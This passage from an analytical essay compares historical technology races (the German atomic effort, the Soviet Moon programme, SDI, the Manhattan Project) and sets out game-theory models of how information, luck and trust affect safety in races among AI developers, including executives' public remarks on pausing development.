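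American officials looked at the same physics and drew the opposite conclusion. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023) that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when it would finish a bomb. The country also had more money, and its factories were beyond the reach of enemy bombers.

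Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the United States tested its first atomic bomb. Germany had no prospect of matching the American pace, and even at that pace it would have lost the war before it had a bomb. If its aim was to win the war, its decision in 1942 not to pursue a full-scale bomb program was probably correct.

In August 1945 the British were secretly recording ten captured German scientists, including Heisenberg, at a country house near Cambridge. The news of Hiroshima astonished the scientists, who had assumed they were ahead. The quitter's curse described earlier requires a firm to see its rival carry on, which Germany could not do because the American project was secret. If German officials had known how much the United States was spending, they might have taken the bomb more seriously.

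### The Soviet race to the Moon

The race to the Moon grew out of an American scare about falling behind. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States was close behind and launched its own four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this episode to show how a public demonstration can make a close rival speed up. In 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first person, Yuri Gagarin, into orbit, President John F. Kennedy set the goal of landing people on the Moon.

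The Soviet government did not approve a Moon landing of its own until 1964. It gave the project less money than Apollo received, and its leading rocket designers fought over how to carry out the landing. In December 1968 American astronauts orbited the Moon. The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, failed on its first flight the following February. Its second attempt destroyed the launch pad on 3 July 1969, and Apollo 11 landed 17 days later.

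The Soviet Union shifted its efforts to other goals in space. It brought back lunar soil with a robot in 1970, put a remote-controlled vehicle on the Moon, and launched the first space station in 1971. It never sent cosmonauts around the Moon, although it had tested a spacecraft for the purpose. But engineers continued to work on the N1 Moon rocket, which failed twice more, in 1971 and 1972. Work stopped in 1974, and the programme formally ended in 1976.

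The five-year delay had several possible causes. The N1 could have launched other heavy spacecraft, and some engineers hoped to outdo Apollo's short visits with longer stays on the Moon. The organizations building it also had jobs and reputations to protect. Work stopped when Valentin Glushko took over the main design bureau. As Staw's experiment on escalating commitment would suggest, a new leader found it easier to abandon the project than those who had started it did. Glushko had also long opposed the N1 and favoured different rockets.

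Soviet officials had never announced a plan to land people on the Moon. After Apollo they presented robots and space stations as their real priorities, and many Western commentators came to believe that there had never been a race. American intelligence knew there had been one because its satellites had photographed the N1 Moon rocket. The Soviet press did not describe the programme openly until 1989, the year American engineers visiting Moscow saw the lunar lander.

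Secrecy made it easier for the Soviet Union to abandon its Moon landing programme. It could drop the project and deny that it had lost, whereas a government that has publicly promised a landing has to explain why it gave up. The decision was still not quick, because officials and engineers inside the programme had their own reasons to continue.

### Did "Star Wars" persuade the Soviet Union that it had lost?

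In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), often called Star Wars. Some American writers credit it with ending the Cold War by showing Soviet leaders that their economy could not sustain another technological race. Others think changes inside the Soviet Union mattered much more.

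For years, historians relied almost entirely on American sources, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee. The papers include official documents and Kataev's notes from the time.

The first large Soviet response to the American Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was to imitate it. In July 1985 the government approved two sets of projects on missile defence and space weapons, meant to create the technical base for a layered defence by 1995. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had already concluded that even prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry went ahead anyway, using SDI to win support for its projects. Because most of these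 already existed, Podvig doubts that the response put any measurable extra strain on the economy.

Between 1985 and 1987, the Soviet leadership lost interest in matching the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Its handling of Skif, a planned orbital laser weapon, shows the change. The government sped up the project in 1985. In February 1987, as the first test spacecraft was being prepared, it cancelled the onboard experiments that resembled weapons tests because they could have undermined arms talks. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit that May, and work on its successor had stopped by September.

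In July 1987 the industry presented cheaper ways to defeat an American defence. One idea was to replace a large missile's single second stage with eight, so that the missile would split into eight targets early in its flight. A defence that could destroy 100 targets at that point could stop 100 ordinary missiles but only 12 modified ones. Other measures included engines that burned for a shorter time, missiles that rotated to spread a laser's heat, and weapons to attack the satellites the defence would depend on.

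The Soviet Union did not deploy the modified missiles, but Podvig argues that having plans for them gave its leaders the confidence to reduce their nuclear forces without first stopping SDI. In 1987 they stopped insisting on limits to SDI and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. On this reading, the Soviet Union gave up one race because it had found a way to do so without losing anything important.

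Kataev's papers are strong evidence of what the defence industry proposed and when the government approved it, but weaker evidence of what the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, privately feared. SDI clearly worried Soviet leaders at the Reykjavik summit in 1986, where they offered deep cuts in offensive weapons and withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit the programme. But if SDI had convinced them that they were beaten, they would have had reason to trade offensive weapons for limits on the programme. Podvig found no sign that they ever considered such a trade outside a general agreement on arms reductions.

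### Why the United States kept building the bomb

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would get one first. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no large-scale programme, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted stronger proof. In November an Allied mission found German research papers in Strasbourg that confirmed the British conclusion.

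The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project on Christmas Eve 1944. *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying that he had stayed until then because he could not rule out that Germany would find a shortcut. Once he learned that Germany had given up, he saw no reason to continue. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. The most common answer, he recounts in *Rotblat Account*, was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared that leaving would harm their careers. These scientists had worried about the question, but Rotblat thought most of their colleagues were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

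Rotblat's departure could not easily persuade anyone else, because security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons with colleagues. They had compiled a dossier falsely accusing him of being a spy, and they imposed the ban even though they conceded that the dossier was worthless. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so colleagues who saw him leave would have learned nothing about the German programme.

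The government had further reasons to continue the project. The bomb could still be useful against Japan, and Rotblat recalled Groves saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Officials also had to justify the cost. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior adviser to Roosevelt, warned that spending was approaching $2 billion and that Congress would investigate if the project failed.

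The rule for staying or quitting explains how the government and Rotblat could respond differently to the same news. Suppose the government valued beating Germany to the bomb at 100 and having the bomb for other purposes at 30. It is 90% confident of success and must spend another 10 to finish. When the German threat disappears, its expected benefit falls from 117 to 27, still well above the remaining cost. Someone who valued only beating Germany would now expect no benefit from continuing and would stop.

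Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to support uranium research in 1939, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb. He regretted the decision to start, but by the end of 1944 stopping would have required the government to give up the new capability and large organization that the Manhattan Project had created.

The United States also continued building nuclear missiles after it learned that it was ahead. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds. By 1961 the Americans knew that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles and that they had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite this "missile gap" to show how a state that wrongly believes it is behind may race harder.

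But the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it learned that the missile gap did not exist. Fear of being behind had helped to start the programme, but it cannot explain why the government deployed so many. The Air Force wanted several times that number, and Kennedy had campaigned on closing the gap. The Soviet Union could also have caught up later, as it did by the end of the decade.

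### What differed between the cases

The table compares what each government had at stake when it received the bad news, or, in the American case, the good news.

| Case | Cost of stopping | Settlement available | Main domestic pressure | Trust in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1912 | Lower status, but the army offered an alternative | None that both sides would accept | Army and navy competed for money | High among civilians, low among naval leaders |
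| Japan, 1922 | Moderate | Yes, with limits on American bases | Cost, against objections from naval staff | High at the top |
| Japan, 1941 | Loss of empire or economic decline | None that its leaders would accept | Army refused to leave China | High about American industry, low about American resolve |
| Germany, 1942 | Seemed low | Not relevant | Urgent demands of the war | High about the time needed, none about the rival |
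| Soviet Union, Moon | Prestige, reduced by secrecy | Not needed | Design bureaus | High after July 1969 |
| Soviet Union, SDI | Low once countermeasures existed | Arms reductions | Defence industry | Growing doubt that SDI would work |
| United States, 1944 | Loss of a weapon with other uses | Not relevant | Money spent and careers | High by the end of the year |

The most useful comparison is between Japan in 1922 and Japan in 1941, because the country, the rival and the type of force were the same. Both times, Japanese leaders believed that the United States could outbuild them. In 1922 they could accept a smaller fleet and still keep their empire, with some protection against attack. In 1941 they could get an agreement only by withdrawing from China. This suggests that the terms Japan would have to accept mattered at least as much as the belief that it would lose. But the comparison is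 far from perfect, because by 1941 Japan was also fighting in China, had a more militaristic government and was running out of oil.

Domestic interests delayed the response in several cases but did not always decide it. For years, Tirpitz and the builders of the N1 resisted evidence that they were losing. The Soviet defence industry won approval for its copy of SDI, then lost the leadership's support when arms talks offered an alternative. Organizations that depend on a race seem most able to prolong it when nobody else in government has an alternative to propose.

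These cases are not a random sample, because races that led to wars or famous machines attract more attention from historians, and from scholars testing theories, than races that governments quietly avoided. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to Argentina and Brazil, which have the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons but have chosen not to. A list of famous races leaves out most such decisions, so it probably makes states look more stubborn than they usually are.

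## Does knowing the size of the gap make a dangerous race safer?

Some technologies could cause a disaster that harms every competitor, and preventing it takes time that could go into winning the race. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that an atomic explosion might, for all anyone then knew, ignite the atmosphere. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he privately urged the American government to delay the bomb for further calculations and tests. Calculations showed that such a fire was very unlikely, but some physicists still worried when they tested the first bomb in 1945.

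AI companies face a similar choice when they divide staff and computing power between making a system more capable and making it safe. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting the same resources among more companies leads them to favour speed over safety and makes a catastrophe more likely once one of them succeeds. How competitors respond to a gap therefore matters to everyone, because a company that is behind may take more care if it accepts defeat than if it still hopes to win.

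### Why a small lead is dangerous

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to its rival, where e is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to both. With full enmity (e = 1), a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

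Suppose both teams know that the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. It would then expect a payoff of almost s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. The laggard therefore accepts defeat only if s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s. The most safety the leader can afford is

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

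With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.5 would lose to a laggard that chose just under 0.3. The laggard would take that risk because a 30% chance of success is better than certain defeat. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1, it can take every precaution and still win, so there is no risk.

### Can more information increase the danger?

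Whether publishing everyone's capabilities helps on average depends on how often the teams turn out to be close. Suppose there are two teams with full enmity, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following results:

- **Neither team knows any capabilities, including its own.** Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it would also add a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams take every precaution and the risk is zero.
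- **Each team knows only its own capability.** Each sets its safety at half its capability, because a strong team can expect to win without cutting corners. The overall risk is 1/3.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The leader's safety equals its lead, and the overall risk is 5/12.

Publishing capabilities makes some races much safer and others much more dangerous, as two examples show.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
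|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 40% | 0 |

When two strong teams don't know each other's strength, each assumes it is probably ahead and is careful. If they learn that they are almost level, they drop nearly all their precautions. A strong team that learns its rival is weak is under less pressure to rush.

Armstrong and colleagues call this a "curse of too much information", but the curse does not always apply. The table compares the case above with two others.

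| Race | No information | Own capability only | All public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, capabilities up to 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, capabilities up to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, capabilities up to 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the second race, capability matters little compared with cutting corners. A team that knows only its own capability takes at most a third of the possible precautions, even at maximum capability. If it could see that its rival was 0.25 behind in capability, it could take half, because a rival with mild enmity would rather lose than run a large risk. More generally, when capabilities vary by no more than the level of enmity, the race is safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own, for any enmity below 1.

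In the third race, information makes little difference, and adding three teams does far more harm than publishing capabilities does in the first.

A race is always safest when the competitors have no information, but that is hardly a policy option. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this situation, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Companies that now test their models against their competitors' cannot go back to not knowing, and can only choose how much to tell one another.

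### How luck changes the result

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, so either of two evenly matched teams can guarantee a win by being slightly less careful than the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their model, decisiveness measures how much a lead in performance (capability minus safety) improves a team's chance of winning. A team with a lead of 0.2 wins 73% of the time when decisiveness is 5, and 88% of the time when it is 10. As decisiveness rises without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' version, in which luck plays no part.

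When two competitors know they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2 divided by the product of decisiveness and enmity, capped at 1. With full enmity and a decisiveness of 5, the safety level is 0.4. The next table compares the risk of disaster with and without luck when capabilities are public and enmity is full.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Risk without luck | Risk with a decisiveness of 5 |
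|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 58% |
| 1 | 0 | 17% |

Luck makes close races safer because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory, but it makes lopsided races more dangerous because the laggard may still win. In the last row, the laggard takes only a quarter of the possible precautions and wins about one race in five, and those wins account for nearly all the risk.

Publishing capabilities therefore leads rivals to take fewer risks when they are far apart and more when they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the reduction in risk-taking is the larger effect unless decisiveness is high. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range up to 1.44, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a performance lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time.

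Even then, the harm from publishing may be small. With the same enmity and capabilities but no luck, the risk under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas is about 49% whether capabilities are public or private. High decisiveness alone does not make publishing harmful. The race in the earlier table with an enmity of 0.5 involved no luck, and public information was still safer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that competitors should reveal their capabilities early in a technology's development, when progress is unpredictable, and keep them private near the end. This would be hard to do, because nobody can measure decisiveness directly, and competitors that had shared information for years would still know roughly where they stood after they stopped. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

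They illustrate the theory with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | The missile gap: high risk |
| Capabilities public | The space race after Sputnik: high risk | States that have stayed out of nuclear races: low risk |

The cases fit the theory only loosely. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race, but the gap between it and the superpowers was large. Fear of a missile gap explains only the start of the American build-up, so credible figures on Soviet missiles in the 1950s might have slowed it only at first.

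### Two things these models leave out

Both models so far assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a team that goes on to lose may also run dangerous tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues also studied races in which the loser's precautions matter. The two teams with full enmity that know nothing about their capabilities, which range up to 2, face no risk of disaster when only the winner's precautions count. If the winner and the loser contribute equally to safety, each team halves its precautions and the risk rises to 50%. Each cuts back because it still gets the full gain in speed, while its own precautions now determine only half of the risk if it wins.

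In these models, competitors also cannot leave the race, so evidence of a gap can make them more careful but cannot make them withdraw. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If a laggard would quit when it learned how far behind it was, as in ε-preemption, publishing a large gap could reduce the risk more than these calculations suggest.

### When catching up makes a laggard more careful

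A close race is not always more dangerous than a lopsided one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, each state can wait or deploy the technology. A state that knows more can deploy a more powerful version, or a less powerful version more safely. Both states always know how much the other has learned.

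As a simplified example, suppose the leader will win unless the laggard acts now. The laggard's best version has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 30% chance of winning. Otherwise the leader wins. Losing lowers the laggard's payoff by 0.4, which is its level of enmity, and a disaster lowers it by 1.

If the laggard deploys, it has a 40% chance of avoiding defeat, whether by winning or otherwise, which is worth 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. That exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, 0.10, so it deploys. If its version had only a 10% chance of winning, it would have a 20% chance of avoiding defeat, worth 0.08, so it would wait.

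Suppose the laggard catches up, and its extra knowledge lets it deploy an equally powerful version with only a 1% risk of disaster. Catching up makes the race safer if the laggard had been willing to take the 10% risk, but may make it more dangerous if the laggard had been waiting, because it now has a version worth deploying.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* reports the same pattern in the full model. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard is capable, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those who are level may not risk cheating, but those only somewhat behind may see a shortcut as their only chance.

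By contrast, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller gap between two teams always means more danger, because catching up does not teach the laggard anything about safety. Which model fits better depends on how the laggard would close the gap. A state that caught up through its own research might learn to control the technology, while one that stole a finished system might not. People in the laboratory AI race could not learn to make unsafe development safer, and there was only weak evidence that falling behind made them less careful.

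Making the technology safer can also increase the overall risk of disaster. In one of Stafford and colleagues' numerical examples, with an enmity of 0.3, a laggard does not deploy its best version if doing so carries a disaster risk of slightly more than 17%. If safety research reduces that risk to slightly less than 17%, the laggard deploys and the overall risk rises. Lower enmity never increases the risk of disaster in this model, whatever the gap.

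### When would a leader pause?

Roussel and colleagues consider two states that can either race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost all economically useful work, or pause to make it safe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Their model has four possible outcomes:

- **Preemption.** Both states race.
- **Trust.** Both states pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race.
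- **Subversion.** The leader pauses and the laggard races.
- **Safe Harmony.** Both states pause.

The outcome depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of a safe win. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas for a winner-take-all race, shows how many times greater the harm would have to be than the benefit. "Low luck" means a decisiveness of 10, and "high luck" means 5.

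| Leader's advantage | Luck | Both race if the cost is below | In between | Both pause if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | 1.6 | Trust | 8.9 |
| None | High | 0.8 | Trust | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | Low | 1.4 | Subversion | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | High | 0.7 | Subversion | 1.6 |

A known gap can make a pause more secure. When luck plays little part in who wins, two equal states are certain to pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If one state has a lead of 0.2, that threshold falls to 3.6. The leader will probably win anyway, so it pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard can count on that pause.

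If the cost is between 1.4 and 3.6, however, the laggard races while the leader pauses, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader still prefers to pause, because the added danger of racing would outweigh the better chance of winning.

Uncertainty about who will win makes a pause easier to sustain because racing brings a smaller advantage. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races while an equally matched rival pauses wins 82% of the time when luck plays a small role, but only 68% when it plays a large one. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always builds superintelligence. The result therefore doesn't show how states would respond to evidence that superintelligence is infeasible, although Roussel and colleagues describe the luck as uncertainty about whether it is possible.

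### How much depends on the assumptions about a pause?

The 15% figure comes from surveys of expert opinion. Among more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale, although the median forecast for human extinction was often about 5%. These opinions about AI in general do not measure how much danger a state would add by racing instead of pausing.

For two equal states with low luck, raising the figure to 30% lowers the cost at which a mutual pause becomes possible from 1.6 to 0.6, but raises the cost at which it becomes certain from 8.9 to about 21. The second threshold rises because a state in the model that takes twice the risk also gains twice the speed. If the risk doubled but the gain in speed did not, the two thresholds would fall to 0.3 and 3.1. The results therefore depend on how much speed a state gains by taking more risk, which the surveys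 do not measure.

Giving the states only two choices also makes a pause look more stable than it may be. Suppose two equal states have paused, luck matters little, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good. Each state expects a payoff of 0.50. A state that raced at a 15% risk would win more often but expect only 0.45, so the pause holds. If it could instead race at a 5% risk, it would win 62% of the time and expect 0.53, and so break the pause. Roussel and colleagues say that a third option would be more realistic, but they expect it to be rational only in very specific circumstances.

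In the paper's formulas, two states that pause remain in competition, and one of them eventually builds superintelligence with no risk of catastrophe. The payoff from pausing would be different if a pause only reduced the risk, or if research never made the technology safe.

Two of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The algebra is correct regardless, but the affiliation is a reason to check which assumptions favour a moratorium. The assumption that a pause leads to a perfectly safe win clearly favours one.

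### Can a pause survive secrecy?

Roussel and colleagues suspect that a moratorium would be easier to sustain if states were less sure of the gap between them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In its model, two companies continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable company gets ahead of safety research. The companies can resume after a pause, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* stopping is permanent.

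Two equally capable companies can both keep to the pace of safety research if each threatens to race once it sees the other speed up. But speeding up becomes more attractive if the companies can hide new systems until release, because one can then build a lead before its rival responds.

Suppose racing for a year raises a company's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 15%. The interest rate is 10%, and safety research advances half as fast as a racing company. If being ahead of safety research carries a 3% annual risk of disaster, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that mutual restraint can last only if companies keep their systems hidden for no more than about 11 months. If the annual risk is 5%, the limit rises to almost five years, because cheating is more dangerous for the cheater too. At 2%, restraint fails even if companies release their systems immediately, and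 at 10% it can survive any delay in release.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their unreleased systems. The evaluator might not have to publish the size of the gap. To keep holding back, each company mainly needs to know whether its rival is keeping to the agreed pace. An evaluator could in principle report that without revealing exactly how capable either company's systems are.

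## What if winning would ruin the winner too?

Even the leader cannot win a race if developing the technology is likely to destroy everyone involved. A firm that learns this cannot make itself safe by quitting, because it remains exposed while a rival continues. Its decision therefore depends on whether it expects the rival to stop too.

### How far will two firms go?

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study this problem in the August 2026 version of *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two firms advance at the same steady speed until each stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls as its rival's improves. Until both have stopped, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, at a rate that depends only on the more advanced of the two technologies. Once both have stopped, the danger disappears and they keep earning money from what they have built.

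Suppose two firms share a market, and each firm's profit is its share, which equals its technology divided by the two firms' combined technology. If both have been developing for t years and one stops developing, the other's profit grows by 1/(2t) a year. That is 10% after five years and 5% after ten. With a disaster rate of 0.05 a year, each further year puts about 5% of all future profit at risk, so advancing stops being worthwhile after ten years.

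If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond this limit. A firm that stops after ten years knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue, because even a lead over a firm that has stopped is no longer worth the risk. The first firm can therefore stop without fear of falling behind.

Firms may stop before the limit, but Fudenberg and Koh show that at least one will go as far as a monopolist would. In this example, a monopolist would not advance at all, since it would already have the whole market. With an interest rate of 10%, the two rivals go all the way to ten years. They face a 39% chance of disaster on the way, and each ends up with half the market, as it would have if both had stopped at the start.

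Evidence that the technology is more dangerous makes firms stop earlier, but it may not make them any safer. If the disaster rate were 0.1 a year, the limit would fall to five years, and the chance of a disaster before firms reached it would still be 39%. The higher yearly risk and the shorter time cancel out exactly only because of how profit depends on technology in this example.

### Waiting for the other firm to stop

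A firm may not learn for some time that its rival has stopped. Suppose that, as in the earlier example of hidden AI systems, a year's progress raises a firm's own profit by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 15%, and the interest rate is 10%. The disaster rate is now 0.25 a year, high enough that both firms would like to stop together immediately. News that a firm has stopped takes five years on average to reach its rival. The table, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, shows what each outcome is worth to a firm, in multiples of its current annual profit.

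| Outcome | Worth to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10.00 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm stops when it finds out | 8.57 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival stops when it finds out | 4.29 |
| Both race until disaster | 3.33 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival never does | 2.00 |

Each firm would rather stop first than race until disaster, but would much rather stop second. Both therefore have a reason to wait, and the technology may advance past the point where they would have stopped if each could learn instantly that the other had stopped. If that news travels fast enough, the wait is short, and the upper limit on their average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in the news. If the news takes more than ten years on average in this example, stopping first is worth less than racing, and the firms may race until disaster even though both would prefer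 to stop together.

### What if the rival might never stop?

So far, each firm has been sure that the other would stop if stopping made sense. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival will never stop, perhaps because its managers do not believe in the danger. Here, a firm's trust in its rival means its confidence that the rival is willing to stop.

Suppose the two firms have agreed to stop today. Each can stop as agreed or continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. If the rival does stop, waiting for proof lowers the firm's payoff by 1.43, from 10.00 to 8.57. If the rival never stops, waiting raises it by 1.33, from 2.00 to 3.33. Keeping the agreement is therefore better only if trust is above 48%. By the same kind of calculation, a firm would stop first, without expecting its rival to stop at the same time, only if its trust was above 58%.

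These thresholds produce three zones:

- If trust is below 48%, the firms always race until disaster.
- If trust is between 48% and 58%, they may stop together or race until disaster. Neither will go first.
- If trust is above 58%, a firm gains by stopping first when its rival would otherwise keep racing. Two willing firms may still both hold out, but if trust is 80%, the chance that they race until disaster is at most 12%.

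Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof, so the firm needs more trust to keep an agreement to stop on a particular day. The next table shows both effects and what happens when each firm's trust is 45%.

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Outcome if trust is 45% |
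|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 44% | 75% | They stop together or race until disaster |
| 5 years | 48% | 58% | They race until disaster |
| 3 years | 56% | 42% | Two willing firms race until disaster at most 76% of the time |
| 1 year | 75% | 25% | Two willing firms race until disaster at most 17% of the time |

Better monitoring can therefore hurt before it helps. Cutting the delay from seven years to five destroys the agreement without giving either firm enough reason to stop first. Cutting it to one year makes stopping first attractive. But even with no delay, a firm would not stop first if its trust was below 17%.

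The delays are long because the example unfolds slowly. If profits, danger and discounting all moved four times as fast, a five-year delay would shrink to 15 months. The result also depends on the assumption that stopping is permanent. A firm that could restart if its rival didn't follow would risk less by stopping first.

### What AI executives say about slowing down

At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country took part. He replied, "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

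In another session, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that he would prefer that. *Racing to Ruin* presents Amodei's reply as an answer to the question about a pause, but he was supporting only a slower pace. He added that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to reach.

Transformer describes the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Hassabis's answer suggests a different problem. If he would stop if everyone else did, his company needs confidence that its rivals will stop more than it needs a reason to stop. But he gave up nothing by saying so, and an executive who intended to keep racing could have said the same.

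In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. In September, Amodei called for slower development to give safety research time to catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk voiced support.

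Critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, dean of the University of Chicago's public policy school, gives another self-interested reason a firm may want regulation (UChicago Harris, 2026). Rules that bind the whole industry reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

### When can companies hold back without a government?

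In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that two companies can hold back without government intervention if the danger is large enough. In this model, as described earlier, disaster threatens only when a company gets ahead of safety research. Suppose that profits and the interest rate are the same as before, companies see each other's progress immediately, and safety research advances half as fast as a racing company. What happens depends on the disaster rate when a company is ahead of safety research:

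- Below 2.5% a year, the companies cannot sustain a slower pace.
- Between 2.5% and 10%, they may either keep to the pace of safety research or race.
- Above 10%, they can still keep to that pace, and racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium. A company slightly ahead would gain by holding back for a while, even against a rival that was certain to race.

At a disaster rate of 5%, keeping to the pace of safety research is worth 13.3 times a company's current annual profit, and racing is worth 10 times. The companies may still race, because one that slowed down alone would fall behind and remove the danger only briefly. At 2%, racing is worth 14.3 times, so both companies prefer it even to mutual restraint. These figures count only the companies' own profits, so a race that both prefer could still be a very bad risk for everyone else.

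Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because a company that limits itself to the pace of that research gives up less growth. If safety research advanced four-fifths as fast as a racing company, the two thresholds would fall to 1% and 4%.

### Racing when success is worth less than nothing

A firm may race even if it expects success to leave it worse off than if nobody had raced. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this happens in their model of artificial general intelligence when the market exceeds a critical size. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author, told UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

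As a simplified example, suppose winning safely is worth 100, a catastrophe costs every firm 1,000, and racing costs 10. If two firms race, each is equally likely to win. If only one races, it wins, and if neither does, both get 0. The risk of catastrophe is the same whether one firm races or both do.

| Risk of catastrophe | Racing alone | Both racing | Stopping while the rival races | Confidence needed that the rival will stop |
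|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +35 | −12.5 | −50 | Races even if certain |
| 10% | −20 | −65 | −100 | 64% |
| 15% | −75 | −117.5 | −150 | 30% |
| 30% | −240 | −275 | −300 | 9% |

At a risk of 5%, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. At a risk of 15%, a firm expects to end up 75 worse off even if it is certain to win. It will stop if it is at least 30% confident that its rival will stop too; otherwise it races.

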